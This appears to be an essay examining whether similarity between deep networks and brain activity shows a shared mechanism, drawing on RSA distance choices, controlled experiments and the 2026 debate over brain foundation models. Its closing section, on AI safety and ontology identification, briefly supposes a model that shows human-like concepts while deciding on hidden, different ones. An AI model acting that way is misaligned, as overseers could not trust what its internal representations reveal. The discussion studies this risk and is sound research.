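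A claim about mechanism also has to specify a level of description. Guest and Martin point out that modern processors carry out some instructions before it is certain that the program will need them, so the steps in the hardware can differ from those in the code. Two computers can therefore run the same program by different physical steps. Nobody thinks a network and a brain share a mechanism at the level of chips and cells, so a claim that they share one must be about something more abstract, such as which features they compute and in what order.

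### When prediction is evidence

Science rarely proves its theories by deduction, and Guest and Martin themselves say they don't recommend using deductive rules for inductive problems. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the observations better than its rivals do, but observations can support a theory this way only if its rivals predict something different. Astronomers measured how much the sun's gravity bends starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919. The result was good evidence for Einstein's theory because that theory predicted twice as much bending as Newton's did. Measuring the fall of an apple would not have helped, since both theories predict almost exactly the same result.

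Bayes' rule shows how much a high alignment score should change our minds:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{same})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{different})}$$

Here "same" means that the network and the brain region share a mechanism. Suppose that, before seeing the score, we think there is a 10% probability that they do, and that a network with the same mechanism would have a 95% chance of a high score. If networks with other mechanisms had an 80% chance, a high score would raise the probability of a shared mechanism only to 12%. If they had a 5% chance, a high score would raise that probability to 68%.

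We don't know how likely a network with a different mechanism is to match the brain equally well, but the chance is probably not small when the test uses ordinary photographs, because very different architectures often score about the same. Experiments for which the networks make different predictions, such as the tests of neural control that the Kempner Institute describes, can lower that chance. But it also has to include mechanisms that nobody has thought of yet, so a network that matches the brain better than every known alternative can still have the wrong mechanism.

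*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on a blog about statistics and the philosophy of science, describes a test that does separate two explanations. A network seemed to classify objects as well as people did. Researchers then rearranged the parts of each object without changing the parts themselves, for example by moving the upper part below the lower one. People changed their answers, but the network did not. It had evidently learned to use the parts, while people used their arrangement. Researchers could not have found this difference with the original images, because the parts alone were enough to classify them.

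### Which similarities are relevant

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a similar response, and Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that this choice already involves a claim about mechanism. The argument relies on a theory that a model explains how the brain does something if the model's parts correspond to parts of the brain's mechanism and depend on each other in the same way. For object recognition, the relevant parts are the properties of a region's activity that later regions use to identify the object.

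The two most common distances in RSA make different assumptions about which properties of a response later brain regions use. Correlation distance leaves out response strength, which makes sense if later regions ignore strength too, whereas Euclidean distance makes sense if they use it. Comparing the same network with the brain using both distances therefore tests for two different mechanisms.

Grujičić illustrates this with a 2014 study in which Ramírez and colleagues examined a face-responsive brain region while volunteers saw faces at five angles, from one profile to the other. They compared the hypothesis that each neuron prefers a single view with the hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as a face turned 45 degrees to the left or to the right. The single-view hypothesis explained the brain's RDM better when they used correlation distance, but they could not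 tell the hypotheses apart when they used Euclidean distance. The choice of distance therefore affected a substantive conclusion, because the hypotheses come from competing theories about whether the brain's representation of a face depends on the viewing angle.

Grujičić concludes that there is currently no basis for choosing between the measures, because researchers seldom test which one is relevant to object recognition. The technical reasons for preferring one distance to another, such as how noise affects it, concern how accurately we can measure the distances. But a distance can be measured accurately even if it depends on something that later regions ignore.

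This problem seems solvable. Grujičić suggests testing several networks on unusual images, such as silhouettes and drawings, and checking whether networks with similar geometries make similar mistakes. A measure that rated two networks as nearly identical when their mistakes were quite different would probably be tracking something irrelevant. Changing the activity directly would be even better, and this is easy in a network. Researchers could rescale a layer's responses so that they were equally strong for every image, then see whether the network's answers changed. This would show whether the later layers use response strength, but not whether the brain does.

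Grujičić also makes the bolder claim that current networks don't usefully describe even a possible mechanism. By contrast, Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing showed that neighbourhoods can become segregated simply because people prefer not to be in a local minority, which gave researchers a specific cause to look for. A network trained only to label photographs doesn't narrow the search in the same way, since its designers had no particular theory of how the brain represents objects.

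This second claim is less convincing, because a trained network has a definite mechanism even if nobody has worked it out yet. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts and computations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that a mechanism found in a model can become a precise hypothesis about something outside it, such as the brain. Scientists would then have to test the hypothesis with independent evidence, because the model may have found a different solution.

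### Controlled experiments and flexible models

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) reject the common claim that deep networks are the best models of how people recognize objects. They think the field relies too much on prediction. Instead of competing to make the best predictions, they want researchers to build models that explain the results of controlled experiments, in which the experimenter changes one variable to test a hypothesis. Psychologists have already run many such experiments on human vision, so models have plenty of results to explain.

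Such experiments can also separate features that vary together in ordinary photographs. The severe-testing post quotes critics who say there are too few such tests on networks because peer review rewards researchers for showing that networks and people are alike.

A controlled experiment is not always enough to identify a mechanism either. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024) changed the energy of images (roughly, the strength of the visual signal) and found the same effects on behaviour in people and networks. Researchers had proposed that the effects in people come from an increase in both the internal signal and its variability, and this explanation also held for the networks. But the paper says that the similarity may come from the images themselves, in which case many different systems would behave the same way.

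The journal published Bowers and colleagues' article with replies from other researchers. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for modelling the mind. They argue that networks let researchers study the whole range of representations behind human thought while still attending to individual psychological findings. In another reply, Tal Golan and colleagues argue that networks can in principle implement any computational mechanism, so the failures of current ones can't refute network models in general. They see networks as a language for expressing theories, each of which researchers can test and reject.

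The review *The neuroconnectionist research programme* takes a similar view. It borrows the idea of a research programme from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists should judge a series of related theories by whether it keeps leading to successful new predictions. On this view, if a network relies on texture where people rely on shape, researchers have reason to build a better network rather than abandon networks altogether.

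This is a good defence of using networks in neuroscience, but it doesn't support claims about the mechanism of a particular network. If networks can implement any mechanism, we learn very little about how a model works from knowing that it is a network. The evidence for one mechanism over another has to come entirely from the model's brain score, and Bowers and colleagues object that a score on uncontrolled photographs can't provide it. The two sides could agree on a practical test, since someone who treats each network as a theory should want experiments that could show the theory to be wrong.

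### The debate in 2026

The argument has since spread to models trained directly on brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain, large networks trained on vast amounts of brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or started building them in 2026. On 11 November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether understanding the brain requires a model of the body.

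Guest and Martin's objection is even more serious for networks trained to reproduce brain recordings, because the training already explains why they resemble the brain. When a network trained only to label photographs resembles the brain, a shared mechanism is one candidate explanation. Networks trained on brain recordings could still help researchers find a mechanism by allowing experiments that would be impossible in a person, but the researchers would have to confirm the results in real brains.

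In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), Mineault expects capable networks and brains to converge by default, and argues that neuroscientists should therefore study where they diverge. Networks still explain only about half of the variance in neural responses in high-level visual cortex, and this figure has hardly changed in ten years, so neuroscientists cannot simply wait for AI models to improve.

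More training doesn't seem to be closing the gap. Mineault cites a 2025 study by Linsley, Feng and Serre, in which networks with classification accuracy above about 70% explained less of the variance in these neurons than less accurate networks did. In a 2025 study by Gokce and Schrimpf, more training data kept making networks' behaviour more like people's, but their similarity to neural activity levelled off. Networks can therefore come to answer more like people without their internal activity becoming more like the brain's, as we would expect if different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

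### The limits of what we know about the brain

Even if a network layer and a brain region shared a mechanism, this would explain the layer only as far as neuroscientists understood the region. Guest and Martin point out that the field does not yet know, or agree on, what the brain's mechanisms are. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (2021) similarly argues that it is too early to accept networks as validated models of human vision, partly because we don't understand many aspects of vision. It recommends studying the differences between networks, people and other animals to find out which features of a visual system are essential for a task.

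The problem is worst in the parts of a network that are hardest to interpret. Neuroscientists know a good deal about early visual areas such as V1, but comparing a network's first layer with V1 adds little, because researchers can already find edge detectors in that layer by looking at its filters. Later layers are harder to understand, and they tend to resemble later visual areas, which neuroscientists also understand less well.

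Face-responsive regions are among the best-studied later areas. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which damaging, silencing or stimulating face-selective neurons affected face perception. We therefore know that these neurons help with face perception, but not what computation they perform or how they work with other regions. If a network layer shared their mechanism, we could conclude that it also helps recognize faces, but we still wouldn't know the steps by which it does so.

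Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment that shows how much more evidence it takes to identify a mechanism. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has planned, neurons in the front of both halves of its brain stay active. When researchers briefly silenced these neurons in one half, their activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both halves, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. The researchers concluded that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Recording alone could not have shown this, because both halves are active while the mouse waits.

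Experiments like this are rarely possible in people, but they are easy in a network, where researchers can record every unit and switch any of them off. So it usually makes more sense to use networks to generate ideas about the brain than the other way round. Grujičić describes researchers who treat networks as artificial model organisms, comparable to laboratory mice. Brain data can still suggest where to look in a network, but an experiment on the network itself is usually a more direct test than another brain scan.

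Researchers even disagree about whether "computation" is the right description of what brains do. Two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated the question in The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (December 2026). If brains don't compute the way networks do, a network and a brain region could have very similar responses without sharing a computation.

### Looking for human concepts inside a model

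Some AI safety researchers are interested in these comparisons because they want to know whether human concepts can be found inside a model. For example, a developer might want to check whether an AI system expects its plan to harm anyone. This would be much easier if the system had an internal representation that corresponded to what people mean by "harm". If its concepts were completely different from ours, the developer would first have to work out how to translate between them, a problem known as ontology identification.

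Similar representations in brains and networks would be a hopeful sign. They would also support the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that most learning systems will summarize the world's structure with much the same concepts. A more speculative idea is to use recordings of human brain activity to steer a model's behaviour.

A 2024 literature review concluded there was only weak evidence that brains and current AI systems naturally converge on the same representations. It found that researchers disagreed widely about how to measure similarity and interpret the scores, and it advised against basing major decisions on them. The review considered the best evidence to be experiments that used a model to choose stimuli that changed brain activity as predicted. Since then, researchers have found dimensions that many networks share with the brain, but also network units whose responses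 can't be predicted from recorded neurons, so the newer evidence on convergence is mixed.

Partial convergence might not be enough for safety. According to the review, a model could have some human-like representations alongside others that are quite different. It might use the human-like ones to predict what people will believe or say, while basing its own decisions on the others. A developer who found a representation of harm would still need to check that the model used it to make decisions. Even in the human brain, as Hu and colleagues note, many visual areas carry information about an object's category, but only some of that information predicts how people categorize the object.

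The vision experiments also cover only some of the relevant concepts. They can show that a network and the brain both distinguish faces from buildings, but a safety researcher may care more about honesty or consent. A photograph of two people shaking hands doesn't show whether one of them is lying, so a network could match the visual cortex's responses to it perfectly without having a concept of lying.
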